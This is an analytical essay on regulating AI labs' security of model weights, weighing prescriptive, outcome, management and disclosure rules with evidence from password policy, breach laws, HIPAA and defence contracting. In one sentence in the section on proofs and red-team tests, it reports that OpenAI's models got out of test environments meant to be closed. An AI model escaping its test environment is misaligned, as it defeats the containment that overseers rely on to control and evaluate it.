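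The employees also had to take a general security course every year, but those who had just taken it clicked about as often as those who were overdue. The training they got after clicking may have had poor results because people ignored it. More than half the sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees formally completed fewer than a quarter. Those who finished an interactive exercise were 19% less likely to click on a later email, but they may have been more conscientious to begin with. An earlier trial with 14,000 employees of another organisation found no benefit from this kind of training and some signs of harm.

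Even so, the US health department recommends both kinds of training to medium and large healthcare organisations, and many firms buy it partly to satisfy regulators and insurers. In Marsh McLennan's data, training ranks above multi-factor login. It may have benefits that the trial didn't measure, such as prompter reports of suspicious emails. But if training appears to have a large effect in a comparison between firms and a barely detectable one in a randomised trial, the comparison's other results are somewhat suspect too.

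Labs should assume that someone will click a phishing link. Some login methods, including some hardware keys, don't give a fake website anything it can reuse, so they protect the account even if its owner is fooled. NIST requires such a method at the highest of its three levels of login security.

### Forced password changes

Forced password changes are the best-known example of a security measure that was widely required but rarely tested. For decades, administrators made users choose a new password every few months. The argument for this was reasonable. When the practice began, cracking a password could take months, so changing it regularly might keep the user ahead of the attacker. A change would also lock out an undetected intruder. The rule was easy to check because password expiry is a setting in the login system.

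By 2010, organizations had been making users change their passwords regularly for over 25 years, but no one had measured how much this hindered attackers. Zhang, Monrose and Reiter (2010), in *The Security of Modern Password Expiration*, measured it using the password histories of more than 7,700 closed accounts at the University of North Carolina. They assumed that an attacker knew someone's old password and tested how easily the attacker could work out the new one. Their program tried the small changes people make when forced to choose a new password, such as turning "tar!heel1" into "tar!heel2", starting with those most likely to succeed.

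An attacker who had stolen the file of scrambled passwords and could test guesses on their own computer would have found the new password for 41% of accounts, in less than three seconds per account. An attacker who had to guess at the login page would have got into 17% of accounts, in fewer than five guesses on average.

Forced password changes would still have shut some intruders out, since more than half of the accounts in the study withstood even the first kind of attack. Zhang and colleagues couldn't test the common complaint that frequent changes drive people to simpler passwords, because they had no data from a system without expiry. But they showed that the benefit was much smaller than the rule's supporters had assumed, and the rule inconvenienced every user several times a year.

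Mandatory password changes remained in use for many years after the 2010 study. According to Security Intelligence, NIST had already suggested in 2009 that other parts of a password policy, such as password strength, might do more good. Yet the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, was still making its own staff change their passwords every 60 days when Lorrie Cranor, a password researcher, became its chief technologist. According to an account on Slashdot, she asked the agency's social media staff about the advice to change passwords often, and they replied that it must be good advice because the FTC followed it. The agency's security chiefs asked her for research, and the 2010 study was the most relevant she could find. FTC (2016) then published the story as a lesson for companies, remarking that "what was reasonable in 2006 may not be reasonable in 2016".

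NIST changed its guideline on regular password changes in two steps. In the previous version, NIST said that organisations "should not" demand them, a term it uses to discourage something without forbidding it. The July 2025 version forbids the practice: "Verifiers and CSPs SHALL NOT require subscribers to change passwords periodically." (Verifiers and CSPs are the organisations that check logins and issue the means to log in.) They must still force a change if there is evidence that someone has compromised the password. This revision of the guidelines took almost four years, with two public drafts and nearly 6,000 comments, according to NIST (2025). Some websites still tell users to pick a new password every month or two.

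A law passed in 2000 to make password changes compulsory would have done little for security, even though nearly all the experts would have supported it and inspectors would have found it easy to enforce. Correcting the mistake would have meant persuading the legislature to repeal the law, whereas NIST could correct it, though slowly, through an ordinary revision of a guideline. The example is also a reason not to treat agreement among specialists as proof, and such agreement is most of what supports the higher levels of RAND's scale.

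### Where the evidence stops

Most of this evidence concerns attackers who try many victims and move on when one proves difficult. A state that wants a particular lab's weights will keep trying. Google's login checks stopped 76% of targeted attacks, which sounds respectable. But if an attacker could make ten independent attempts, each with a 24% chance of success, the chance that at least one would work is

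1 − 0.76¹⁰ ≈ 94%

Real attempts are not independent, since a hardware key that defeats one fake website will probably defeat the next nine. The calculation only shows why a lab can't use a success rate measured across millions of accounts to predict how it would fare against one determined attacker.

There are also far fewer cases to study among AI labs. Microsoft's percentages imply roughly 700 million accounts in each of its two groups, whereas only a handful of companies train the most capable models, and each has built its systems differently. Even if all of them reported every attack, there would be very little data for statistical analysis.

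The controls that distinguish SL4 and SL5 include hardware that limits outgoing data and networks with no outside connection. Woods and Seymour's review contains no evidence on these controls comparable to the results on multi-factor login, so there is little evidence for them beyond the judgement of RAND's specialists.

Even without breach statistics, part of the case for strong defences follows from how the technology works. Suppose, for illustration, that a model's weights take up two terabytes and the servers that hold them can send out only ten gigabytes a day. Copying the whole file would then take 200 days, which gives the lab time to notice. The uncertainty is whether an attacker could get the weights out faster, for example by compressing them, using a second connection that everyone has forgotten, or having somebody walk out with a disk.

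Herley and Van Oorschot made a similar point about mathematical proofs of security in a 2017 paper that Woods and Seymour quote. A proof about a model of a system guarantees something about the real system only if the match between the two is as rigorous as the proof, and often it isn't. In July 2026, OpenAI's models got out of test environments that were supposed to be closed. A red-team test can find such a mismatch, but passing one doesn't prove that none exists.

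### Who knows what

Officials often say they lack the expertise to regulate AI security. They lack three kinds of knowledge, and different people have each kind.

One kind is general knowledge of which controls tend to stop which attacks. It is patchy, but most of it is public, so an official who reads the literature can know nearly as much of it as a lab's security chief. The main difficulty is putting it together. When Indiana University's cybersecurity centre, CACR, designed a security assessment for the state's local governments, it found no existing standard that it could sensibly apply as a whole. According to CACR's *Applying a Practical, Evidence-Based Approach to Cybersecurity Controls*, its staff collected and analysed whatever systematic studies they could find.

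An official can't learn from any publication how a particular lab's systems are built. Only the lab knows which servers hold copies of the weights, which accounts can reach them, and what would break if it cut a connection. The insurance data suggest that such details can determine whether a control reported on a questionnaire actually works. Even if an official learned them all, that knowledge would go out of date each time the lab rebuilt something.

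Intelligence agencies know the most about what state attackers can do, because they see operations that never become public and some carry out such operations. In early 2025, Mitch and colleagues interviewed 17 people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity about where labs needed help. Their proposals include sharing intelligence with labs, letting them use government vetting for their staff, and having government teams, with a lab's permission, attack its systems the way a foreign intelligence service would. The sample included few current employees of AI labs, and some officials were reluctant to talk during a change of administration.

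A rule that drew on what both the labs and the agencies know would be better than one based on either alone, but it would still lack good evidence on the strongest defences. A lab can say whether its data cap works as designed, and an agency may be able to say how it would try to get around the cap. Neither has published any record of how often such defences hold when a top cyber power attacks them, though agencies may have some evidence from their own classified networks.

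Evidence about regulation itself is also lacking. Mitch and colleagues examined seven American security regimes, in industries from nuclear power to health care, for signs of which approach protects best. They could not draw firm conclusions because there was too little public data on how secure the regulated firms were.

Their report nevertheless includes a table rating four possible regimes for AI labs by the "level of security achieved". Government-enforced standards get "high" and self-regulation gets "low". These ratings are forecasts, based mainly on how strict the standards could be, how many labs they would cover and how much power the regulator would have. They may well be right, but they assume the required controls would work.

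Regulators generally know much more about compliance than about security. An inspector can count the firms that have installed a control, but prevented thefts leave no trace and successful ones may stay hidden for years. Records from other regulated industries therefore show fairly well what different rules made firms do, but much less reliably whether the firms became harder to attack.

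## How much must an official know to write each kind of rule?

An official who writes a prescriptive rule needs to know a great deal before it takes effect, because she has to pick the right control. If she writes a management rule, she can know less at first, but someone will later have to judge whether each lab's plan is good enough. People who recommend flexible rules to governments that have little expertise tend to overlook the need for that later judgment.

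Suppose a government wants to make sure that no outsider gains the account of an employee who can reach a lab's model weights. It could turn this one aim into four different rules:

- Disclosure rule: each year, a lab must publish how it protects the accounts that can reach its weights, and it must report any takeover of such an account within 15 days.
- Prescriptive rule: a lab must require a hardware security key for every login to an account that can reach its weights.
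- Outcome rule: a lab must prevent outsiders from taking over any account that can reach its weights.
- Management rule: a lab must work out how outsiders could take over such accounts, write a plan to reduce the risk, carry it out and review it every year.

### One aim written four ways

An official drafting the disclosure rule only has to know that staff accounts give access to the weights. To enforce it, she checks that the report arrives on time and, if she can, that it is true. A lab could truthfully report that all its staff use multi-factor login but leave out that some of them get their codes by text message, or that the help desk resets logins for any caller who sounds convincing. Readers must judge for themselves whether the accounts are safe, and few could do so from such a report.

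The official could ask a better question, such as what share of these accounts can log in without a hardware key. Most readers would understand an answer of 30%, and an auditor could check it. But an official who thinks to ask this already knows most of what she would need to require the keys. Publishing the answer may also help attackers, which is one reason California lets labs redact such passages. If only an authority sees the full text, it needs experts who can interpret that text.

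Requiring a lab to report on its security can help even if nobody reads the report. Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, treat disclosure as an elementary form of management rule when its purpose is to make managers pay attention to a problem. For example, a security chief who has to count the accounts with access to the model weights may find some she had forgotten.

The prescriptive rule requires more knowledge at the start. An official who prescribes a measure needs a good understanding of the hazard, the remedy, the technology and the way the firms work, according to the National Academies' *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (2018), a study of how governments regulate pipelines and offshore oil. The evidence for hardware keys is good, so requiring them is fairly safe, but the official still has to word the rule carefully. An administrator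 may have no permission to read the weights but be able to grant it to herself. If the rule covers only accounts that already have permission, an attacker can use her account to reach the weights. If it covers every account, it also applies to the ones that training programs use to load the weights, and those programs can't press the button on a key.

Enforcing this rule is much easier than drafting it. An inspector can compare a list of accounts with the login system's settings without knowing why the keys work. But a lab can follow the wording and still be exposed, for instance if malicious software on a laptop takes over a session after the employee has logged in. Even perfect compliance achieves little if the prescribed control is a poor one, as forced password changes were.

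The outcome rule is short and matches the government's aim exactly. But read literally, it requires perfect security, which no lab can deliver against an intelligence agency. If the official softens it to "reasonable" or "adequate" protection, she still has to decide what that means. To enforce the rule, she also has to find out about takeovers, and a skilled intruder may stay hidden for years. The rule also discourages labs from looking, because a lab that monitors its accounts closely will find more violations than one that doesn't.

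To write the management rule, the official can borrow the usual steps of a risk assessment and leave the details of login systems to the lab. Reviewing the lab's plan is harder. The plan may cover phishing thoroughly, and the lab may follow it fully, but it may never mention the help desk. Only a reader who knows how intruders get into accounts will notice the omission.

### When a duty to plan makes sense

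Coglianese and Lazer argue that the choice between the last three kinds of rule depends on two things: how much it costs the government to measure the result it wants, and how much firms differ from one another and change over time.

If the government can measure the result cheaply, it can set an outcome and let each firm find the cheapest way to reach it. If the firms are alike and change slowly, it can prescribe one technology that suits them all. If the result is hard to measure and the firms differ, neither approach works well, and there is a case for requiring each firm to make its own plan, because firms know their own operations better than an official does.

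Most of an AI lab's security fits this last description. Thefts can stay hidden, and each lab has built its own systems and keeps rebuilding them. Staff logins are an exception, since they work in much the same way across labs. The theory can therefore support a prescriptive rule for logins and a management rule for test environments at the same lab.

A duty to plan doesn't guarantee a good plan, or that anyone will follow it. Coglianese and Lazer model this as two decisions by the firm. First it decides whether to spend C on making a plan. Then it decides whether to carry the plan out, which would bring it a net gain or loss of M. The firm expects a penalty of P₁ if it makes no plan, and P₂ if it makes one and ignores it. These are average penalties, so a $10 million fine that the firm has a 20% chance of paying counts as $2 million. A firm that already has a plan will carry it out if

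M > −P₂

In the original model the firm learns M only by planning. If it can guess M correctly from the start, it will make a plan and carry it out, rather than do nothing, if

M − C > −P₁

In an invented example, a $2 million study of how attackers could get into staff accounts would show that a lab should rebuild its login system. Rebuilding would cost $10 million but reduce the lab's own expected losses by only $6 million, so M is $6 million minus $10 million, or −$4 million. The lab will rebuild the system only if it expects to pay more than $4 million for ignoring its plan and more than $6 million for not making one.

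The lab would rather pay a single fine of $1 million, the most California can impose per violation, than do the rebuild, even if it were certain to get caught. With a fine of $600 million, which the EU could impose on a company with a turnover of $20 billion, a chance of just over 1% of getting caught would be enough to make it do the rebuild. Large fines can therefore make up for infrequent checks, but not for a lack of expertise, because the lab could write a cheap plan that never mentions the rebuild. If no official can recognise the omission, the lab's expected penalty is zero, whatever the size of the fine. Coglianese and Lazer warn that when a regulator can't evaluate the planning, firms will probably adopt the plans that cost them least.

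Sometimes a firm's own interest is enough to make it follow a plan. Massachusetts required companies that used large amounts of toxic chemicals to plan how to use less, but did not require them to carry out their plans. In one survey, about 80% of facilities had still carried out at least some of the projects they had identified. A planning requirement can work this way when firms have overlooked ways to save money. It might get a lab to delete forgotten copies of its weights, which costs little, but probably not to pay for defences that mostly benefit outsiders.

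Under rules that the US Department of Agriculture issued in 1996, each meat and poultry plant had to analyse where contamination could occur, set limits at the critical points, monitor them and keep records. The department had inspectors at every plant, but they could only check whether a plant followed its plan, not whether the plan was any good. In 2000 and 2001 the department reviewed 47 plants in depth and found significant violations at 44, including 42 that had not fully analysed their hazards. Officials in its two largest inspection offices said they might need five more years to review all their plants' plans.

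Even so, the department found Salmonella about 10% to 60% less often after the rules took effect, depending on the product. There was no comparison group, so other changes may have contributed, but the figures suggest that a management rule can do some good even when officials are bad at judging plans. The department could also test meat for Salmonella and set limits on it, so it could tell if the plans were failing. A regulator of AI labs has no similar test for stolen accounts.

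### What counts as an outcome

Politicians and companies often ask for "performance-based" security rules, by which they seem to mean rules that set a result and let the firm choose the method. In *Cybersecurity Regulation*, Dempsey (2022), who teaches law at Berkeley, argues that a rule is performance-based only if the regulator can specify, measure and enforce the performance it wants. He argues that most rules called performance-based are not.

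His model case is the American rule on child-resistant caps for medicine bottles. In a test with 200 children aged about four, at least 85% must fail to open the cap within five minutes. The rule describes the test in detail, including that the children must be told they may use their teeth, but doesn't explain how to design a cap. It also allows a definite level of risk, since a cap can pass even if 15% of the children open it.

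A duty to "prevent unauthorized access" to computer systems has no such measure. Dempsey says the duty seems to involve a prediction about the defences, and that its drafters can't have meant that firms must stop every attacker. He adds that nobody seems prepared to adopt a binding rule requiring firms to keep out 85% of attackers. The outcome rule for staff accounts isn't performance-based by his definition either.

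A government could try to imitate the cap test by sending red teams to attack a lab's accounts. Suppose a lab passes if it withstands 19 independent attempts. A lab whose defences let 15% of such attempts through would pass with a probability of

0.85¹⁹ ≈ 4.6%

so a pass would be fairly good evidence that its failure rate was below 15%. But it would be evidence only about attackers like the testers. Next year's four-year-olds will be about as good at opening bottles as this year's, whereas attackers learn, and an intelligence agency that fails once can try something else.

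*Which Cyber Regulations Fit Which Sectors?* (Healey, 2023) builds on Dempsey's argument. Healey, a Columbia University scholar who has worked on cybersecurity in the White House, sorts rules by whether they command means or ends and whether they are specific or general, two distinctions he takes from Coglianese's later work. A rule that commands a specific end is performance-based in the strict sense, while a general duty to plan or manage is a management rule. He calls rules that command general ends, such as a duty to deal with incidents promptly, "principles-based".

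Healey compares two American rules on software flaws to show how confused the debate has become. The Defense Department tells its contractors to correct flaws "in a timely manner". A cybersecurity directive for pipeline operators, since replaced, gave them 15 days to fix critical flaws that attackers were known to exploit and 30 days for the rest. Critics of the pipeline directive called for something more performance-based. Healey thinks it was already one of the most performance-based cyber rules ever written, and that the critics wanted a management rule or a statement of principles.

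His example is open to dispute. One can measure whether a firm has met a deadline for fixing flaws, but installing a fix is an action, and the outcome the government cares about is fewer break-ins. Dempsey had counted the directive's deadlines among its most prescriptive features. Columbia University SIPA's *Comments on Cyber Regulatory Harmonization* (2023), which drew on Healey's then-forthcoming article, lists a very similar duty to fix known exploited flaws under means rather than ends.

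But Healey is right about the label. The National Academies' *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design*, a chapter of their 2018 study, gives "performance-based" as a common name both for rules that set a measurable result and for rules that require a management system. This confusion can do harm because, as Dempsey points out, it suggests that regulators hold firms to a result when they can check only whether the firms have the required policies.

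Regulators can measure a few security outcomes. In 2003, American financial regulators told the firms that settle the market's trades to aim to resume work within two hours of a disruption. They could measure this because anyone could see whether such a firm was running. A comparable measure for a lab might be how long it takes to lock a stolen account, which an inspector could time in a drill. This would cover only part of the original aim, since an intruder can do a lot of damage in an hour.

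By 2020 the regulators had moved to a general principle and asked the boards of financial firms to decide how much disruption they could tolerate. The EU's demand for "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" is also a general principle. Healey thinks such principles suit industries with experienced security teams, provided that a strong supervisor backs the rule. Without clear supervision, a firm may think it dealt with an incident quickly in eight hours, then receive a fine from a regulator who expected two. One security chief told Healey that companies may not want specific rules but people in his job do, because they can then show that they did what the government asked.

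### Do flexible rules need less expertise?

Mitch and colleagues studied American security regimes and listed the advantages and drawbacks of prescriptive and flexible standards. Their flexible standards include outcome rules and rules that let a firm fit its controls to its own risks.

| | Prescriptive standards | Flexible standards |
|---|---|---|
| Advantages | Same protection at every firm; easier to enforce; easier to understand and adopt | Suit varied firms; leave room for new methods; encourage firms to think about security |
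| Drawbacks | Rigid; may encourage firms to tick boxes | Firms may invest too little; supervision is complex, costly and hard to extend to many firms; heavy burden on small firms |

A rule that every chemical site must have a fence, for example, makes little sense for a university laboratory on an open campus, where controlling who enters the building would be better. A flexible rule lets the university make that choice. But someone then has to approve its plan, and Mitch and colleagues note that auditors' views of what is sufficient are subjective.

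An official needs little expertise to draft a flexible rule, because the firms supply it. She can require a risk assessment of staff accounts without having seen a lab's login system. She may also need little expertise to check compliance if the lab's interests mostly coincide with the public's. Coglianese and Lazer suggest that it may then be enough to check how much effort the firm put into its plan, for instance whether it hired trained people and studied the causes of accidents. But AI labs bear only part of the harm from a theft, so an official who checks only their effort will fail to notice when they leave out measures they would rather not pay for.

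US offshore regulation suggests that a management rule can take more expertise to enforce than a checklist. The regulator had about 125 inspectors for more than 2,000 oil and gas facilities, and it could manage with few technical experts because most inspections followed a checklist. When it added a management rule, it had trouble hiring and training people who could audit the companies' plans, so it required companies to hire independent auditors. It still had to be able to judge those auditors.

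Britain and Norway rely more heavily on management rules. According to the National Academies, they employ relatively large staffs to oversee fewer than 500 facilities between them, and British officials spend days on a platform talking with workers and managers. Many of these platforms are huge, so the kind of rule doesn't entirely explain the difference in staffing. Canada's pipeline regulator reported that, with its existing staff, a single audit of a company's management systems could take nearly a year.

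Some of the drawbacks in the table matter less for AI labs. Small American gas utilities complained that they lacked the engineers to design their own safety programmes and preferred to be told what to do, but the leading labs have large budgets and security teams. There are also only a handful of them, so a dozen good specialists might be able to study every lab's plan closely, which a food regulator with thousands of plants can't do. The work would still require specialists, and they would have to return whenever a lab rebuilt its systems.

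If an official prescribes the wrong control, every lab has to install it until the government changes the rule, whereas if she approves a lab's bad plan under a management rule, only that lab is less safe. But she can consult outside experts before writing a prescriptive rule, and ordinary inspectors can then enforce it. Under a management rule, she needs experts for as long as the rule is in force.

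Governments can put a broad duty in the binding rule and specific measures in guidance, which is easier to revise. Coglianese and Lazer describe this as one way to keep a rule flexible while making clearer what regulators expect. The EU has done something similar with Article 55 and its code of practice. Someone still has to know enough to write the guidance and to decide whether a lab that takes different measures is just as safe.

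## What happens when firms report on their own security?

American firms have had to report on their own security for more than twenty years, with modest results. Laws that make firms disclose data breaches probably reduced identity theft by several per cent, and by more where firms also had to notify a regulator. However, one large study found no effect. In health care and defence contracting, firms judged for themselves whether they met the government's requirements, and auditors later found that many had neglected basic measures.

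### Who has to act on a report

A report improves security only if it leads someone to act. *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) studies state laws that make firms notify people whose personal data they have lost, and describes two ways such a law could work. The people affected can protect themselves, for instance by closing an account, and firms may invest in security to avoid the cost and embarrassment of sending the notices.

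Embarrassing firms into improving works best when outsiders can understand a report, compare firms and take their business elsewhere. When restaurants had to disclose their hygiene quality, inspection scores rose and fewer people got sick from the food, according to research that Romanosky and colleagues review. But health inspectors produced those scores, and diners could easily choose another restaurant.

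Investors seem to care less. In another study they cite, share prices fell by 0.6% on the day a company disclosed a privacy breach, and the effect was short-lived. Even so small a fall could matter to a lab with a very high valuation. The invented lab from the earlier example stands to lose $1,000 million from a theft of its weights and spends $35 million on security. Suppose investors value it at $500 billion. A lasting fall of 0.6% would cost its owners another $3 billion, so L rises to 4,000 and

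(0.1z + 1)² = 0.02 × 4,000 = 80

The lab would then spend about $79 million, almost halfway to the $131 million that would be best for society. But if only one theft in four became known, the extra loss would average $750 million, and the lab would spend only about $49 million. If investors soon reversed the fall, the lab would spend even less.

Regulators can also use reports to learn which attacks succeed, if they have comparable reports in one place and staff who can interpret them. They can use reports to decide whom to inspect as well, but then they need inspectors with the power to demand evidence. In an essay for The Regulatory Review, the legal scholar David Thaw notes that American health regulators learned of notable security failures through breach notices.

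### Breach notices and identity theft

California's breach law took effect in 2003, and by 2018 every state had one. Because the states acted at different times, researchers could compare those that had a law with those that didn't yet. Romanosky and colleagues did this with the identity thefts that victims reported to the FTC from 2002 to 2009, counted by state and half-year. Their regression controlled for lasting differences between states, national trends, income, unemployment and other kinds of fraud. They found no sign that states with more identity theft had passed laws sooner, which would have distorted the comparison.

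The Kansas City Fed (2016) cites a published estimate that breach disclosure laws reduced identity theft by an average of 6.1%. The estimate is somewhat fragile, since Romanosky explained in a message posted by Dissent (2010) in *Recommended* that an earlier version of the study found no effect. Any effect is hard to detect because much identity theft has nothing to do with a firm's breach. In one telephone survey, 12% of victims traced the crime to their dealings with a firm, and 56% didn't know the cause.

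*Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?* (Kesari, 2024) examined the laws' individual provisions, using data up to 2020. It compared each state that adopted a provision with a "synthetic" state, a weighted mix of states without the provision whose combined identity theft had followed the same path until adoption. The estimated effect is the gap in identity theft that opened between the two afterwards.

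| Provision | Change in reported identity theft |
|---|---|
| Basic duty to notify the people affected | −5.6% |
| Firms must also notify a state regulator | −9.6% |
| Firms must also notify credit reporting agencies | −7.7% |
| Fixed time limit for notices | −9.3% |
| Duty covers encrypted data if the thief also gets the key | −11.5% |
| Victims can sue | −3.4% |
| Firms must send notices even if they judge the risk to be low | +4.9% |

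One can't add these figures together, because each comes from a separate comparison. Kesari can't tell why notifying a regulator helps, beyond the general point that regulators have more skill and resources than the average consumer. The increase in the last row is odd. One possible explanation is that people stop reading notices if they get too many, as some critics of the laws had predicted. Another is that notices prompt more people to report thefts they would otherwise have ignored, though Kesari found little evidence for this.

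The data have weaknesses that no method can fix. Many victims never report the crime, and only about half of the states' attorneys general and consumer agencies send their complaints directly to the FTC's database. The Kansas City Fed's study also linked time limits and encryption provisions to more identity theft, the opposite of Kesari's result, but both studies linked notice to a regulator to less identity theft.

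*Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?* (Greenwood and Vaaler, 2023) found no fall in the number or size of breaches after states passed these laws. The count could have stayed level even if security improved, because the laws also bring to light breaches that firms would once have kept quiet. But Greenwood and Vaaler also found no long-term fall in the misuse of stolen data, which increased reporting doesn't explain as easily. They suggest that the states' standards were too inconsistent and that too little of the information reached the public.

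Judging by these studies, public reporting by firms on their own security helps a little at most, and the case for also reporting to a regulator is somewhat stronger.

### Reports on top of a security programme

A disclosure rule might work better if firms also had to run a security programme. Thaw (2014) tried to test this in *The Efficacy of Cybersecurity Regulation*. Federal rules had required hospitals and financial firms to run such programmes since the early 2000s, while most other firms faced no security regulation until breach-disclosure laws arrived. Many of those laws exempted encrypted data, so Thaw treats them as, in effect, prescriptive rules requiring encryption.

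Thaw took 2,107 American breaches between 2000 and 2010 from a public database, of which 810 were in health care and finance. Reports rose steeply as the breach laws spread, then began to fall around the summer of 2008. He assumed that by then all firms knew about the laws and obeyed them, so he took fewer reports to mean fewer breaches. Reports from the previously unregulated firms fell almost four times as fast as those from hospitals and financial firms.

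Thaw takes this as evidence for the management rules, even though it seems to count against them. He argues that hospitals and financial firms improved slowly because they already had decent security and less room to improve. He infers that combining management rules with breach laws may be up to four times as effective as breach laws alone.

That number is weak evidence. The trends would look the same if hospitals and financial firms had simply made less effort. Their decline was also not statistically significant (p = 0.12), and Thaw acknowledges that the ratio depends on the starting date. He had no count of unreported breaches.

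His interviews with security chiefs at large companies are more informative. They liked rules that let them choose their own defences, but said their employers might not pay for those defences without outside pressure. A breach law provided that pressure, though sometimes clumsily. One chief was told to "encrypt all the laptops" without extra resources, so other security work may have suffered. Another found the FTC's case against the retailer TJX useful when defending security measures inside his company. Thaw recommends a general duty to plan, with a few specific requirements added, and the interviews support this better than the statistics do.

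### Reports to investors

In July 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, adopted a rule on cybersecurity disclosure. A listed company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would consider it important. Each year the company must also describe how it manages cyber risk and how its board oversees that work. The rule doesn't require any particular security control, so it is a test of whether pressure from investors can get companies to improve their security.

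Companies had trouble with the word "material" from the start. Several reported incidents under the new heading without having decided whether they were material, perhaps because it seemed safer to disclose too much than too little. In May 2024 the head of the SEC's corporation finance division asked companies to use a different heading for such incidents, so that investors could tell which incidents were material.

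Materiality is also a poor test for AI security. A company must judge an incident by its importance to shareholders, so a theft that endangers the public but costs the company little may not count as material. The rule also doesn't cover labs that have not sold securities to the public.

Both duties began to apply in December 2023, but the annual one may change. It is part of Regulation S-K, the SEC's main set of disclosure requirements outside the financial statements. In January 2026 the SEC's chairman ordered a review of the whole regulation, which in his view produces "a plethora of undisputably immaterial information" (Atkins, 2026, *Statement by Chair Atkins on Reforming Regulation S-K*). His statement doesn't single out cybersecurity. The SEC took comments until 13 April (Adler, 2026, *SEC Chairman Issues Statement On Reforming Regulation S-K*). Banking groups asked the SEC in 2025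 to repeal the four-day duty.

### Health care: firms assess themselves

American hospitals, insurers and their suppliers must protect electronic patient records under the Security Rule, which the US health department issued in 2003 under the HIPAA law. The rule is mostly about how organisations manage security. Each one has to analyse the risks to its records and reduce them to a reasonable level. Some measures are compulsory. Others, including encryption of stored records, are "addressable", which means an organisation may skip a measure it considers unreasonable in its case, as long as it writes down why and uses an equivalent measure if that is reasonable. No outsider has to approve any of these decisions.

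Since 2009, a disclosure rule has also required any organisation that exposes the records of 500 or more people to tell them, the department and the local media. The department lists each case on a public website that the industry calls the "wall of shame", and its Office for Civil Rights opens an investigation into each one. The combination looks much like the blend Thaw recommends.

In 2016 and 2017, the office examined documents from 166 health-care organisations and 41 of their suppliers to check how well they were following the rules. It reported in 2020 that only 14% of the organisations and 17% of the suppliers were substantially meeting the duty to analyse their risks. The rest of the Security Rule depends on this analysis, because an organisation that hasn't looked for its weaknesses can't sensibly decide which measures are reasonable. Most had been able to neglect the analysis for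 over a decade because nobody asked to see it.

In 2024 the department's inspector general found that the audits had covered only 8 of 180 requirements, none of them physical or technical safeguards, so an auditor could have passed a hospital without learning whether its systems were secure.

The office did not continue the audits. It told Congress that it had started none in 2021 because it lacked the money. Between 2017 and 2022, complaints to the office rose by 69%, to more than 51,000, and the public list of breaches kept growing, but the office had fewer investigators to find out what had gone wrong in each case. Inspections after a breach also come too late for patients whose records criminals already have.

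In February 2024, criminals broke into Change Healthcare, a company that processes medical claims, in a breach that affected about 190 million people. The head of its parent company told Congress that they had used a stolen password on a remote-access page that had no multi-factor login. The evidence for this basic protection had been strong for years, but the Security Rule didn't mention it by name.

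In January 2025 the department proposed to make the rule much more prescriptive. Organisations would have to use encryption and multi-factor login, with few exceptions, and scan for software flaws every six months. Every year they would also have to commission a test attack on their own systems and audit their compliance. The department estimated the first-year cost at about $9 billion. Hospital and technology groups asked President Trump to withdraw the proposal, and by the end of 2025 the department had neither withdrawn it nor made it final. Officials had left these decisions to the industry for more than twenty years before concluding that they should make some of them themselves, and they then found it hard to do so.

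Mitch and colleagues, whose case studies include health care, identify four things a security regime needs: a capable body in charge, clear requirements, a way to verify compliance, and enforcement. They find that regimes work less well when any of these is weak. The Security Rule was weak on verification from the beginning, and its requirements were often vague.

### Defence contractors: from a signature to an inspection

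The Pentagon's contractors hold a lot of sensitive but unclassified information, such as design drawings. From the end of 2017, a clause in the defence procurement rules, known as DFARS, required contractors with such information to meet 110 security requirements from a NIST standard and report cyber incidents within 72 hours. A contractor attested to its own compliance by accepting the contract. It could also list the requirements it didn't yet meet in a plan for meeting them later.

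Unlike most hospitals, these firms were defending themselves against foreign intelligence services. In early 2018 Chinese government hackers took 614 gigabytes of material on submarine warfare from a Navy contractor's unclassified network, the Washington Post reported. The Secretary of Defense asked the department's inspector general to look into contractors' security.

The inspector general's July 2019 audit found that the contractors it visited did not consistently apply the required controls. Some didn't enforce multi-factor login or strong passwords, some left known software flaws unfixed, and some failed to monitor their networks properly. The firms had accepted these requirements by contract, and an assessor could have checked most of them in an afternoon. The audit also found that the department's contracting offices had no process for verifying a contractor's security before awarding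 a contract, and didn't always know which contractors held sensitive information.

From late 2020 the department required contractors to score themselves against the 110 requirements. A firm starts with 110 points and loses one, three or five for each missing control, so the lowest possible score is −203. A score is more precise than a signed assurance and easier to compare, but contractors still calculated it themselves.

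MORSE, a Massachusetts contractor, shows how far off such a score could be. The company gave itself 104 points in January 2021, but in July 2022 a consultant it had hired told it that the true score was −142. MORSE didn't correct the figure until June 2023, three months after it received a subpoena. In 2025 it paid $4.6 million to settle the government's claims, in a case brought by a whistleblower. We can't tell from this case how common false scores are, because such cases only reach the courts when someone inside the firm speaks up or an investigator happens to look.

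The department's more lasting answer is the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which mostly keeps the existing requirements but changes who checks them. Firms with the least sensitive information still assess themselves every year. For much of the more sensitive work, an accredited outside assessor must confirm every three years that the firm meets all 110 requirements, and a senior executive must affirm each year that it still does. Government assessors examine the firms with the most sensitive programmes.

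The department published the first version in January 2020, simplified it in 2021 after contractors complained about the cost, and began putting it into contracts on 10 November 2025. The first phase relied mainly on self-assessment. The second, which makes outside certification a normal condition of the more sensitive contracts, was scheduled to start on 10 November 2026, and full application is due two years later. It is therefore too early to know whether certified firms lose fewer secrets. Replacing self-attestation can take a government years, even when it is the customer and can refuse to buy.

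### Should the public see the reports?

Publishing details of a firm's security can help attackers, for instance by showing them which weak points to look for. A firm that promptly announces a breach can also alert the intruder before shutting him out.

Criminals have tried to use disclosure rules against their victims. In November 2023 a ransomware gang complained to the SEC that MeridianLink, a software company it had attacked, had failed to report the incident within four days, although the rule requiring this didn't yet apply. The banking groups that want the four-day requirement repealed argue that it gives extortionists leverage and interferes with confidential police work. The rule allows a delay only if the US attorney general finds that disclosure would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety.

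These are good reasons to keep technical details from the public, but a firm can still report them to a government authority in confidence and publish only that an incident took place, what kind of harm it could cause and whether an outsider has checked the repairs. Thaw favours reports to a central body over notices to consumers, partly because reports would cost less and partly because they would produce data that researchers badly need. Kesari's results are consistent with this proposal but don't test it, because the states that required notice to a regulator also required notice to the people affected.

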